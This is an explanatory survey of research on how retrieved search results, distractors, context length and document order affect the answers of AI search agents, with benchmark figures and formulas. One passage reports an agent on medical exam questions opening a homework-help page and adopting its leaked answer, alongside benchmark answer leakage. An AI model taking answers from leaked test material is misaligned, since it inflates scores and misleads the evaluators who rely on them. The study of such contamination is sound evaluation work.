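# How the content and order of retrieved evidence affect what AI search agents conclude

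## How a search agent fills its context

A search agent is a language model that issues searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples. People use them for questions that a single search can't answer because the information is spread across many web pages.

A search agent's model works only from its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next step. The context includes the question, the model's earlier reasoning and queries, and every search result so far, whether or not it turned out to matter. After each search, the surrounding software adds the new results. On a hard question, the context can grow to the length of a short novel before the agent answers, and most of it is search results. Researchers have therefore begun to study how the amount, content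 and order of these results affect the answer, and what happens when the software hides, summarises or deletes older ones.

### The loop of reasoning, searching and reading

Most search agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The name is short for reasoning and acting. At each step the model writes its reasoning in plain language, then issues an action, usually a call to a search tool. The text the tool returns is called the observation. In the original experiments, the model could only fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or submit its answer.

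In one example run, which Yao and colleagues wrote by hand for the model to imitate, the agent must find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) At step one, the agent plans to find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns an opening paragraph that doesn't mention an eastern sector, so at step two the agent looks up that phrase within the page and learns that the sector extends into the High Plains. At step three, it searches for "High Plains" and gets a notice that the name covers two distinct regions. The agent then searches for the one in the United States, reads that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and submits that range as its answer.

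The agent could not have written its step-three query before step two, because the words "High Plains" came from the step-two observation. Nothing is removed from the context, so the agent still sees the unhelpful opening paragraph and the useless notice about two regions when it answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write this down compactly. Let $q$ be the question, $\tau_i$ the reasoning at step $i$, $a_i$ the action and $o_i$ the observation. The context at step $t$ is then the question plus every earlier triple:

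$$h_t = (q, \tau_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

and the model draws its next reasoning and action from a probability distribution that depends on all of it:

$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with trained parameters $\theta$. If $a_t$ is a search, the software runs it and appends the result, so the context grows by one triple. If $a_t$ is an answer, the run ends, and the full record of the run is called the trajectory. In the Colorado example, $h_3$ holds the question and two triples. Real systems also put standing instructions and tool descriptions at the top of the context, which stay the same from step to step.

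The agent's own reasoning is in $h_t$ along with the evidence. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, as Yao and colleagues point out, but it does change the context, so a bad guess at step two is still part of the input at step thirty. They saw some of the trouble this can cause even though their runs were limited to seven steps, compared with the 128 that Liu and colleagues allow. In a sample of failed runs that they sorted by hand, 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful and the model then had difficulty recovering. In another frequent pattern, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

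### What one search adds

A retriever picks the documents for a query, and there are two main kinds. A keyword retriever scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words; the standard method is BM25. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the documents closest to the query. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference between the two on hard questions. With whole test questions as queries, the top five results from BM25 contained 1.2% of the relevant documents on average, against 14.5% for the embedding retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Replacing BM25 with the embedding retriever raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 55.9% to 70.1%, with slightly fewer searches.

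A search normally returns a ranked list of snippets, which are short extracts from documents, and the agent may then open a page to read the full text. Liu and colleagues' search tool returns five snippets per query and cuts each off after 512 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), so one search adds at most 2,560 tokens to the context. At that limit, 14 searches add about 36,000 tokens and 33 add about 84,000.

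Those two counts are the median numbers of searches by the agents that searched least and most among the six in the study. Their median contexts at the end were 52,000 and 86,000 tokens, respectively. The multiplication gives only a rough upper bound, since some snippets are shorter than the limit and models divide text into tokens differently, but it does show that most of the context comes from retrieved snippets. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a separate set of runs, in which observations made up over 85% of the content tokens.

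Opening a page adds more text to an agent's context than running a search does. Documents in Chen and colleagues' collection average about 5,200 words, so one full page is longer than the snippets from two searches combined. When they let GPT-4.1 open full documents as well as read snippets, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, though it opened fewer than two documents per question. Part of the reason is probably that a snippet can leave out the answer. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents that contain the answer have it in their first 512 tokens.

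The maximum size of the context is the context window. By 2026 standards, 84,000 tokens is not much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens of input, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Larger windows have mostly removed the danger of running out of room, but most of the research is concerned with how the material affects the answer long before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes context as a finite resource with diminishing returns and calls the loss of performance as the context grows *context rot*.

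"Context engineering", the phrase in that title, means deciding what text a model sees at each step, and in what order. The term became common in June 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had written that he preferred it to "prompt engineering". Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, took it up and described the work as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step". Willison also quotes Riley Goodside, an early specialist in prompting, who had already used the term in January 2023 for the half of prompt engineering that consists of selecting and preparing relevant material. By 2025 there was more material to manage, because an agent's context, unlike a prompt that a person writes once, changes at every step and is mostly filled automatically.

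### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Much of the research on search agents uses two related sets of questions. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to check, and they confirmed that the models of the time could not solve them. A typical question combines several clues. In one that Liu and colleagues discuss, the answer is a state bird, and the clues to the state are the height of the capital building, the rate of population growth, the year of the governor's marriage and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state is Idaho and the bird is the mountain bluebird.

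Agents normally answer BrowseComp questions on the live web. The leading systems scored just above 90% in October 2026, according to Steel.dev, which collects published scores. These scores are of limited use for studying context because they mix the effects of different tools, budgets and ways of handling a long history. The web also changes from week to week, and it now contains the answers. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) treats the original benchmark as compromised for this reason, and Anthropic slightly lowered some of its BrowseComp scores after finding solutions that came from leaked material.

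Leaked answers inflate an agent's score and also change what it does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on medical exam questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In one run, the agent opened a homework-help page containing the answer, dropped its line of reasoning and adopted what it had just read. An experimenter could not use such a run to study how ordinary evidence shifts a conclusion.

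BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which Chen and colleagues built around 830 of the questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the results, marking the passages that justified each clue and searching for replacements where the pages didn't support one. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support some part of the question. Of these, an average of 2.9 are gold documents, which contain enough to derive the correct answer even if it never appears word for word. For example, an author's list of publications is a gold document for the question of how many papers she has written. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues also split each question into about seven simpler queries,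 ran these through Google and added the results. This produced about 76 distractors per question, documents that look relevant but do not support the correct answer.

With labels of this kind, a researcher can find the exact step in a trajectory at which the decisive document arrived, without relying on another model's judgment. The researcher can also calculate retrieval recall, the share of the relevant documents that the searches have found, by simple counting. This isn't possible on the open web, where the total number of relevant documents is unknown. Because the collection is fixed, the same query to the same retriever returns the same documents every time, so an experimenter can change one thing and attribute the difference in results to it.

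*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six models did much worse on average when they searched among distractors than when they didn't search at all. Without any tools, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the strongest model, MiniMax M2.5, reached 44.5%. The models were then given a search tool over the BrowseComp-Plus collection, with every evidence and gold document removed. The average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%.

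*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses they already have. That may be right, but the figures fit other explanations too. The distractors could have led the model to abandon a correct guess, or the context could have been so long that the model lost track of it. The figures would also look the same if the agent withheld a correct guess because it found no source for it. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

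The labels also have weaknesses. Two annotators agreed on a little over 80% of what they cross-checked, and any useful document that nobody labelled counts as irrelevant. The set excludes questions for which o3 found no usable evidence, so those that remain may be somewhat easier to document than the original set. The collection is also tiny compared with the web, but when Chen and colleagues enlarged it to almost 9.8 million documents, the ranking of the retrievers and agents they compared stayed much the same. Researchers were still using the original collection in November 2026, when *CORE* (2026) ran all 830 questions on it alongside a related test with over 550 million documents.

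### Three routes from context to answer

In the formula for the loop, each step outputs the next piece of reasoning and its action, which may be a query, a page to open or a final answer. The context can affect the outcome through any of these three actions, and researchers cannot distinguish these effects from accuracy alone.

What an agent has already read affects which evidence it finds next, because the model writes each new query after reading everything before it. In the Idaho question, an agent running GLM 5.1 took the clue about a neighbouring country to mean that the place could be foreign. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that did not fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 searched one American state after another and got the answer right with almost the same number of searches. Liu and colleagues call it a retrieval gap when an agent fails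 because no gold document ever reaches the context.

An agent may fail to use evidence it has found. Liu and colleagues call it a utilization gap when a gold document is in the context but the answer is wrong. In *LiveBrowseComp*, after a search had returned supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. This probably understates the true rate of use, because a model can use a document without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled evidence for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for itself with the embedding retriever. This gap of 58 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of poor searching, because the supplied documents also came without distractors or failed searches for the model to ignore.

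The context also affects when the agent stops. It may stop searching before it has enough evidence, continue long after it has retrieved the answer, or never give an answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, ended 38% of its runs without a final answer, mostly because the context window had filled up. Some of those runs had already retrieved a gold document.

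A change to the context can help an agent use the evidence it has but make it harder to find more. Deleting old results, for example, might make the remaining evidence easier to use and leave room for more searches, but it might also erase a detail the agent needed for its next query. This is why much of the experimental work starts with a simpler setup, the fixed-document test, in which the model receives all the documents at once and cannot search. Because the model doesn't have to find evidence or decide when to stop searching, the experimenter can add or move a single document and see whether the answer changes.

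## How many documents, and which ones mislead

Adding a document to a model's context makes the context longer, gives the model one more source to compare with the question, and may introduce evidence for a wrong answer. These effects build up together when an agent searches thirty times, so any of them could cause a drop in its accuracy. In a fixed-document test, an experimenter can separate them by swapping a misleading document for a harmless one of the same length, or by adding blank space instead of documents.

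Many of these tests come from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software runs a single search, gives the results to a model and asks it for an answer. The model can't search again.

### A gold passage, a distractor and a random passage

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) used questions that people had typed into Google and 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each. One question is "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", about the spaceship in *Star Wars*. In the gold passage, Solo wins the ship in a card game from Lando Calrissian, who is the right answer. In one distractor, Solo and his co-pilot take the ship back from thieves. This passage shares the names in the question and contains a possible previous owner. The random passages, on the novelist Richard Yates and the version history of Android, are unrelated to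 the question.

The model wrongly answered "Han Solo" both when it read the gold passage alone and when it read two distractors followed by the gold passage. The distractors therefore can't explain the error in this case. Oddly, the model gave the correct answer, "Lando Calrissian", when it read two random, irrelevant passages before the gold passage.

Cuconasu and colleagues found the same oddity over 10,000 questions. With the gold passage alone, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 56.4% correctly. Adding one distractor lowered this to 42.8%, and adding 18 lowered it to 37.8%. One random passage lowered it to 48.6%, but accuracy recovered as they added more, reaching 58.6% with 14. These figures are for prompts with the gold passage right next to the question, where random text did best. Accuracy for another model, MPT, rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon's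 fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight.

The paper also tested a more realistic setup, using whatever passages a retriever returned, whether or not they held the answer. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding 15 random passages raised this to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%, which is the paper's headline figure. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped. The paper recommended retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the context with random text.

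### What happened to the benefit of random text

That advice did not hold up well. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and got nearly the same numbers, then changed the setup piece by piece. In the original setup, the instruction asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The software cut every answer off after 15 tokens and entered the prompt as plain text, without the formatting chat models are trained to expect.

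Under these conditions, the newer Llama 3 got 14.6% right with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. Mazuryk and colleagues read the outputs and found that 73.6% consisted of placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and nearly all of these were wrong. The model had been continuing the prompt as if it were a blank form, and the random passages apparently made it less likely to do so.

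Adding the chat formatting reversed the result. Llama 3 now got 67.5% with the gold passage alone and 35.2% with 14 random passages, largely because the 15-token limit cut off more of its answers. Mazuryk and colleagues then raised the limit to 100 tokens and removed both the five-token rule and the "NO-RES" option. All five models they tested scored 81% to 87% with the gold passage alone, and 14 random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

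One model, Qwen2.5, still gained 2.2 points from random text when the instruction was worded differently. But the new wording alone lowered its score by 11 points when it had only the gold passage, so the 2.2-point gain is weak evidence that random text helps.

Mazuryk and colleagues tried the improved settings only on random passages, so some of the 14 points that Llama 2 lost to a single distractor may also have come from the answer format. Distractors still caused losses in later experiments with newer models and better prompts, but the losses were smaller.

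### Why accuracy rises and then falls

A developer chooses how many search results to pass to the model, and passing more raises the chance that one of them contains the answer. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested how the number of passages affects accuracy, using four models and two retrievers. With e5, a strong embedding retriever, accuracy rose at first as they added passages, then fell sharply or levelled off. With the keyword retriever BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell slightly.

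Some simple accounting helps to explain the shape. Let $R(k)$ be the share of questions for which the top $k$ results include a relevant passage, $u(k)$ the accuracy on those questions, and $m(k)$ the accuracy on the rest, where the model has to rely on memory or luck. Overall accuracy is then

$$A(k) = R(k)\,u(k) + (1 - R(k))\,m(k)$$

More passages can only raise $R(k)$, but they may lower $u(k)$. Accuracy rises while the gain in $R(k)$ outweighs the loss in $u(k)$, and falls once the loss is larger. A good retriever reaches that point sooner because it finds most of the relevant passages early. At 40 passages, e5 had found a relevant one for 90% of the questions and BM25 for 73%, so further results could add a first relevant passage for at most 10% of the questions with e5 and 27% with BM25.

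This would make the two curves differ even if every irrelevant passage did the same damage. Jin and colleagues proposed another explanation, that a stronger retriever also supplies more misleading distractors. They tested this by giving the model exactly one gold passage and a growing number of irrelevant ones, chosen by e5, by a weaker embedding retriever, by BM25 or at random. Here $R$ is always 1, so only $u$ can change. Accuracy generally fell as the number of irrelevant passages grew, and the models did worse with passages from the stronger retrievers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

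Both explanations are probably right. The second also makes sense because an irrelevant passage returned by a good retriever has to look a lot like a relevant one. The usual measure, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, does not capture this similarity. That share was higher for e5 than for BM25, yet accuracy declined more with e5.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

If distractors differ this much, sorting passages into "distracting" and "random" is too crude. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave each passage a score instead. They show a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to answer from the passage or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The score is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

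$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Before scoring, Amiraz and colleagues discard any passage that contains the correct answer or, according to a separate model, implies it, so abstaining is always correct. A score near 0 means that the model treats the passage as useless and abstains, while a score near 1 means that it will almost certainly answer anyway. The test takes little compute because the software only reads a probability and the model never writes an answer.

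The score counts a model as distracted even when it ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore treat the score as a way to rank passages for the same question, which is sensible, but they later apply fixed cut-offs across different questions.

They collected distracting passages in two ways. The simpler was to run an ordinary search and keep the highest-ranked result that was irrelevant, with or without a reranker (a second model that re-sorts the top results). They also tried a variant called answer-skewed retrieval. It subtracts the embedding retriever's numbers for the answer $a$ from its numbers for the question before searching:

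$$E(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_D$ turn questions and documents into numbers, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. The goal is to find passages about the question's subject but not about its answer.

The other way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four types:

- A related-topic passage covers something close to the question. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it gives his son's.
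- A hypothetical passage describes circumstances in which the answer would be different, such as what couples in ancient Rome did for a fifth anniversary.
- A negation passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
- A modal passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, such as a way in which the pyramids "may have been built".

Across 4,700 questions from four datasets, ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of the questions another method produced a more distracting one. Among the generated passages, modal ones were the most distracting on average and related-topic ones the least. Irrelevant search results tended to be more distracting the higher they ranked, and reranking made the top irrelevant results even more distracting.

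Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the score predicts mistakes by pairing the gold passage with one other passage and averaging over both orders. A weak distractor (score below 0.2) lowered the seven models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. A hard distractor (score above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor. Both kinds add just one short passage, so length is unlikely to explain the difference.

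In one of the paper's examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A modal passage mentions a belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and states plainly that this is wrong. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, received both this passage and the relevant one but still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

This passage scored 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 on the large Llama model. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage itself, because different models rank passages in much the same order. Models may well agree on which passages are worse but, as in this example, still differ greatly in how often a passage misleads them.

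They also trained two small Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In one version, the passages were ordinary search results. In the "hard" version, half the questions came with one relevant passage and four strong distractors, and the other half with five strong distractors. On WebQA, a set of questions from outside the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% before training, 42.1% after training on ordinary results and 49.7% after training on the hard set. Training on the hard set gave the best overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons.

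Most of the gain came from questions where none of the passages helped. On the Google questions of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% after hard training, compared with 21.0% after ordinary training. When a relevant passage was present, hard training did slightly worse than ordinary training (59.8% against 62.4%). So the models seem to have learned mainly to disregard bad passages and answer from memory. That is useful when the model can search only once, but a search agent that finds only bad passages should often search again.

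### Length without distraction

All these experiments add text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to add only length. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The problems covered school maths, exam questions and coding, plus a toy task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds three of them.

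The filler was first essays, then blank space, and finally tokens hidden from the model by masking. With masking, the visible text is the same as in the short version, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changes.

Two small open models still got much worse. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 47% on the toy task, from 86.1% to 66.5% on maths and from 57.3% to 7.3% on coding. Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 34 percentage points, depending on the task. Accuracy also dropped when Du and colleagues put the blank space first and the evidence right beside the question, so the distance between evidence and question cannot be the whole cause either.

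Llama's accuracy fell by 24.2% when exam questions were placed among 30,000 tokens of essays, but failure to find the questions is an unlikely explanation. When asked to copy out each question from the same material, Llama reproduced 970 of 1,000 without error, about as many as in the short version. Copying and solving were separate runs, so the test proves that the model could retrieve the text but doesn't quite prove that it did so while solving the problem.

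Larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost nothing on the toy task, 1 point on the exam questions and 7 on maths. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the rows for two tasks are identical and the paper names two versions of the model. Length alone clearly can lower scores, but we can't infer much about the size of the effect in a strong model from results for two small ones.

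Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's maths accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions over many documents.

*Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI search, covers many more models but isolates the effect of length less strictly. Chroma hid a sentence in a long series of essays or scientific papers and asked 18 models about it. All of them became less reliable as the text grew. Because the models had to find the sentence among real prose, the decline reflects both the length of the text and the difficulty of searching through it.

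Chroma's study also tested how text length and distractors combine. One question asks for the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the answer hidden in the text is to write every week. Chroma wrote four near misses to serve as distractors. One gives a professor's advice, one gives the classmate's worst advice, one is about a high school classmate, and in the last the speaker has since changed their mind. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the damage grew as the surrounding text got longer. A distractor that a model handles easily in a short context may therefore mislead it in a long one.

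When Claude models failed, they tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Counterintuitively, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffling kept the words and length the same, so the order of irrelevant text also affects performance.

### Whole documents and newer models

A search agent often reads whole documents, which are much longer than a 100-word passage. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tests models at that scale, using 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. For each question, the model received the source document alone, with two or four distractors, or with two or four random documents. Each added document was 10 to 40 pages long. The random documents were distractors for other questions, so both groups came from the same pool and had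 similar lengths.

Accuracy in each condition, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Source only | 2 random | 2 distractors | 4 random | 4 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

For gpt-5-mini, distractors did more harm than random documents in both the two-document and four-document contexts, and the difference is statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pool the two sizes (p = 0.016). The effect is still small. With four documents, the gap was 4.1 points, or 11 questions out of 270, from a single run. The distractor contexts also had slightly more characters than the random ones, about 6% more with four documents and 11% more with two. Gemini did better with four distractors than with four random documents, probably by chance.

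These losses are smaller than the 6 to 11 points lost to one hard distractor in the experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams chose distractors differently. Luo and colleagues looked for documents on the same topic, whereas Amiraz and colleagues picked passages that had already led a model to answer. A report on the same subject as the source may contain nothing that looks like an answer to a detailed question about the source.

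In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) reported far larger drops, of up to 80%. They tested seven models on 11 datasets covering document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They presented each question alone or with random documents, unrelated chat histories, or distractors made for the task.

The 80% is a relative drop in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that one very low score can drag down. The model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 32.4 to 6.3 on this measure, largely because its score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large drop (45%).

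On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no added material, 85.0% with random documents and 37.4% with distractors. On SealQA, another set of document questions, distractors lowered its score by less than 2 points. Distractors usually do more harm than random documents, but on MultiHop-RAG, random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 70% to 41%, while distractors lowered it only to 63.3%. Lee and colleagues assigned 100 random documents to each question and do not report matching the length of these documents to that of the distractors, so some of these differences may reflect length as well as content.

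The more similar the added material was to the question, the lower the models' accuracy and the longer their reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, which suggests that the models reasoned more because the material looked relevant, not because there was more of it to read. Rewording the prompt helped little. Training that rewarded a model for both identifying the useful source and answering correctly generally worked better than rewarding the answer alone.

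### Is random text harmless?

Nearly all these studies found that distractors do harm, but their results for random text differ. Random text helped Llama 2 in 2024, but made almost no difference once Mazuryk and colleagues fixed the answer format. With four documents, it lowered the scores of the three models in *MUDDLE* by between 1.5 and 3.7 points, and it did serious damage in some of the tests by Lee and colleagues.

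The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement. Mazuryk and colleagues added about 1,400 words and Luo and colleagues added more than 140,000 characters, yet the losses were similar. The task seems to matter more. With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points on the three sets of document questions that Lee and colleagues used, but about 12 on graduate-level science questions and 12 on airline customer-service tasks. Du and colleagues also found the largest losses on problems that require reasoning. The strength of the model matters too, since random documents lowered the scores of the small version of DeepSeek-R1 far more than Gemini's.

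The most plausible reading is that random text hurts a capable model's performance only slightly when the model just has to find a stated fact, and more when it has to reason. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 29 points on MultiHop-RAG does not fit this reading well. Little evidence remains for the original claim that random text helps.

### What changes when the model chooses what to read

In all the comparisons above, someone else chose what the model would read, but a search agent's distractors come from its own queries. The agent that mistook Idaho for the Indian state of Uttarakhand filled its context with pages about Uttarakhand because it had searched for them. An experimenter choosing distractors for that question would be unlikely to include those pages. They probably also mislead in a different way, since they match the agent's current guess as well as the question.

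In the test by Amiraz and colleagues, a model that abstains by answering "NO-RESPONSE" cannot look for more evidence, whereas an agent that finds a passage useless can run another search. That search may turn up the gold document or more distractors. The same distractor could therefore do less harm to an agent than to a model in a fixed-document test, because the agent can check it against other sources. It could also do more harm, because it can send later searches in the wrong direction.

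Results from Lee and colleagues hint that the second possibility is real. They compared models that had tools, including a retriever, with the same models without tools. Tools improved the results when the prompt was clean but made them worse when it contained random or distracting material. In the noisy runs, the agents kept calling the retriever based on what they had misread, which added more irrelevant text to their contexts. But the experimenters supplied the original noise, so the experiment didn't measure how often agents run into this problem on their own.

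## Does the order of documents change the answer?

Some fixed-document tests change only the order of the documents. In a search agent's context, documents appear in the order the agent found them. If the same evidence leads to different answers in different orders, the agent's conclusion depends partly on which documents it happened to find first.

### What order invariance means

Suppose a question $Q$ comes with documents $T_1, \dots, T_n$, and a permutation $\sigma$ sets their order. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, write the prompt as

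$$q_\sigma = T_{\sigma(1)} \oplus T_{\sigma(2)} \oplus \dots \oplus T_{\sigma(n)} \oplus Q$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts end to end. A model is order-invariant if, for every answer $y$ and any two permutations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$,

$$P(y \mid q_\sigma) = P(y \mid q_{\sigma'})$$

Five documents have 120 possible orders, and an order-invariant model gives each answer the same probability under all of them.

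Many experiments use a weaker test than whether each answer stays the same. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only that average accuracy over a whole dataset stay about the same when the gold document moves. A model can pass this test and still change its answers to many individual questions.

An agent's answer should not depend on the order of the documents unless the order carries information that the text does not. For example, if a nurse's undated notes on a patient are filed in the order they were written, that order shows whether the patient is improving, and shuffling the notes removes that information. If every note is dated, the agent can recover the sequence from the text, so its answer should be the same in any order.

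In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave models a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed to opposite predictions. The models followed the more recent source more consistently than they followed warnings that a source was unreliable. When both sources covered the same period, their order in the prompt was irrelevant, but it still affected nearly all the models, which generally did better when the correct source came last.

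Search rank is a subtler case. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out what an ideal reader would learn about position from its training examples. Let $r_j$ be the probability that the document in slot $j$, $x_j$, is the one with the answer. If the distractors are independent of each other, then

$$\log r_j = \log p_j + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

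Here $p_j$ is how often the answer document is in slot $j$, $F_1$ is how likely an answer document is to look like $x_j$, $F_{0,j}$ is how likely a distractor in slot $j$ is to look like $x_j$, and $c$ is the same for every slot. If the answer document is equally likely to be in any slot and the distractors are shuffled, neither $p_j$ nor $F_{0,j}$ depends on $j$, so the ideal reader ignores position.

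The top-ranked search result contains the answer more often than lower results, which is a reason to trust it. But the top position also holds the most convincing distractors, so a convincing document there is weaker evidence than the same document further down.

### *Lost in the Middle*

The best-known test of order is from 2023. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages for each. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The distractors were the passages that an embedding retriever ranked highest among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues then moved the gold passage through the list and left everything else alone. With 20 passages, accuracy in percent was as follows:

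| Model | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of questions correctly with no documents, which was better than it did with the gold passage in tenth place. Its accuracy was high when the gold passage was near the start or end and low when it was in the middle. The size of this dip already varied a lot between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 percentage points between its best and worst positions, but Claude-1.3 lost only about 4, and LongChat benefited little from having the passage at the end.

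The models may have favoured early passages partly because search results usually list the best first, but this explains at most a small part of the advantage at the start. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, the U-shaped curve remained. Accuracy fell slightly when the relevant passage was at the start and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end.

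### Retests on later models

The dip is now much smaller on similar questions. Li and colleagues ran a 20-document version on eight models, from one with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 to 3.5 points for the rest. Most curves were still U-shaped. Two DeepSeek models had flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering.

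A gap of 2.1 points amounts to only about ten of the test's 500 questions. The distractors were also easier than in 2023, because Li and colleagues drew them at random from the dataset instead of retrieving them. This may explain some of the improvement, although Liu and colleagues still found a dip with random distractors. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points.

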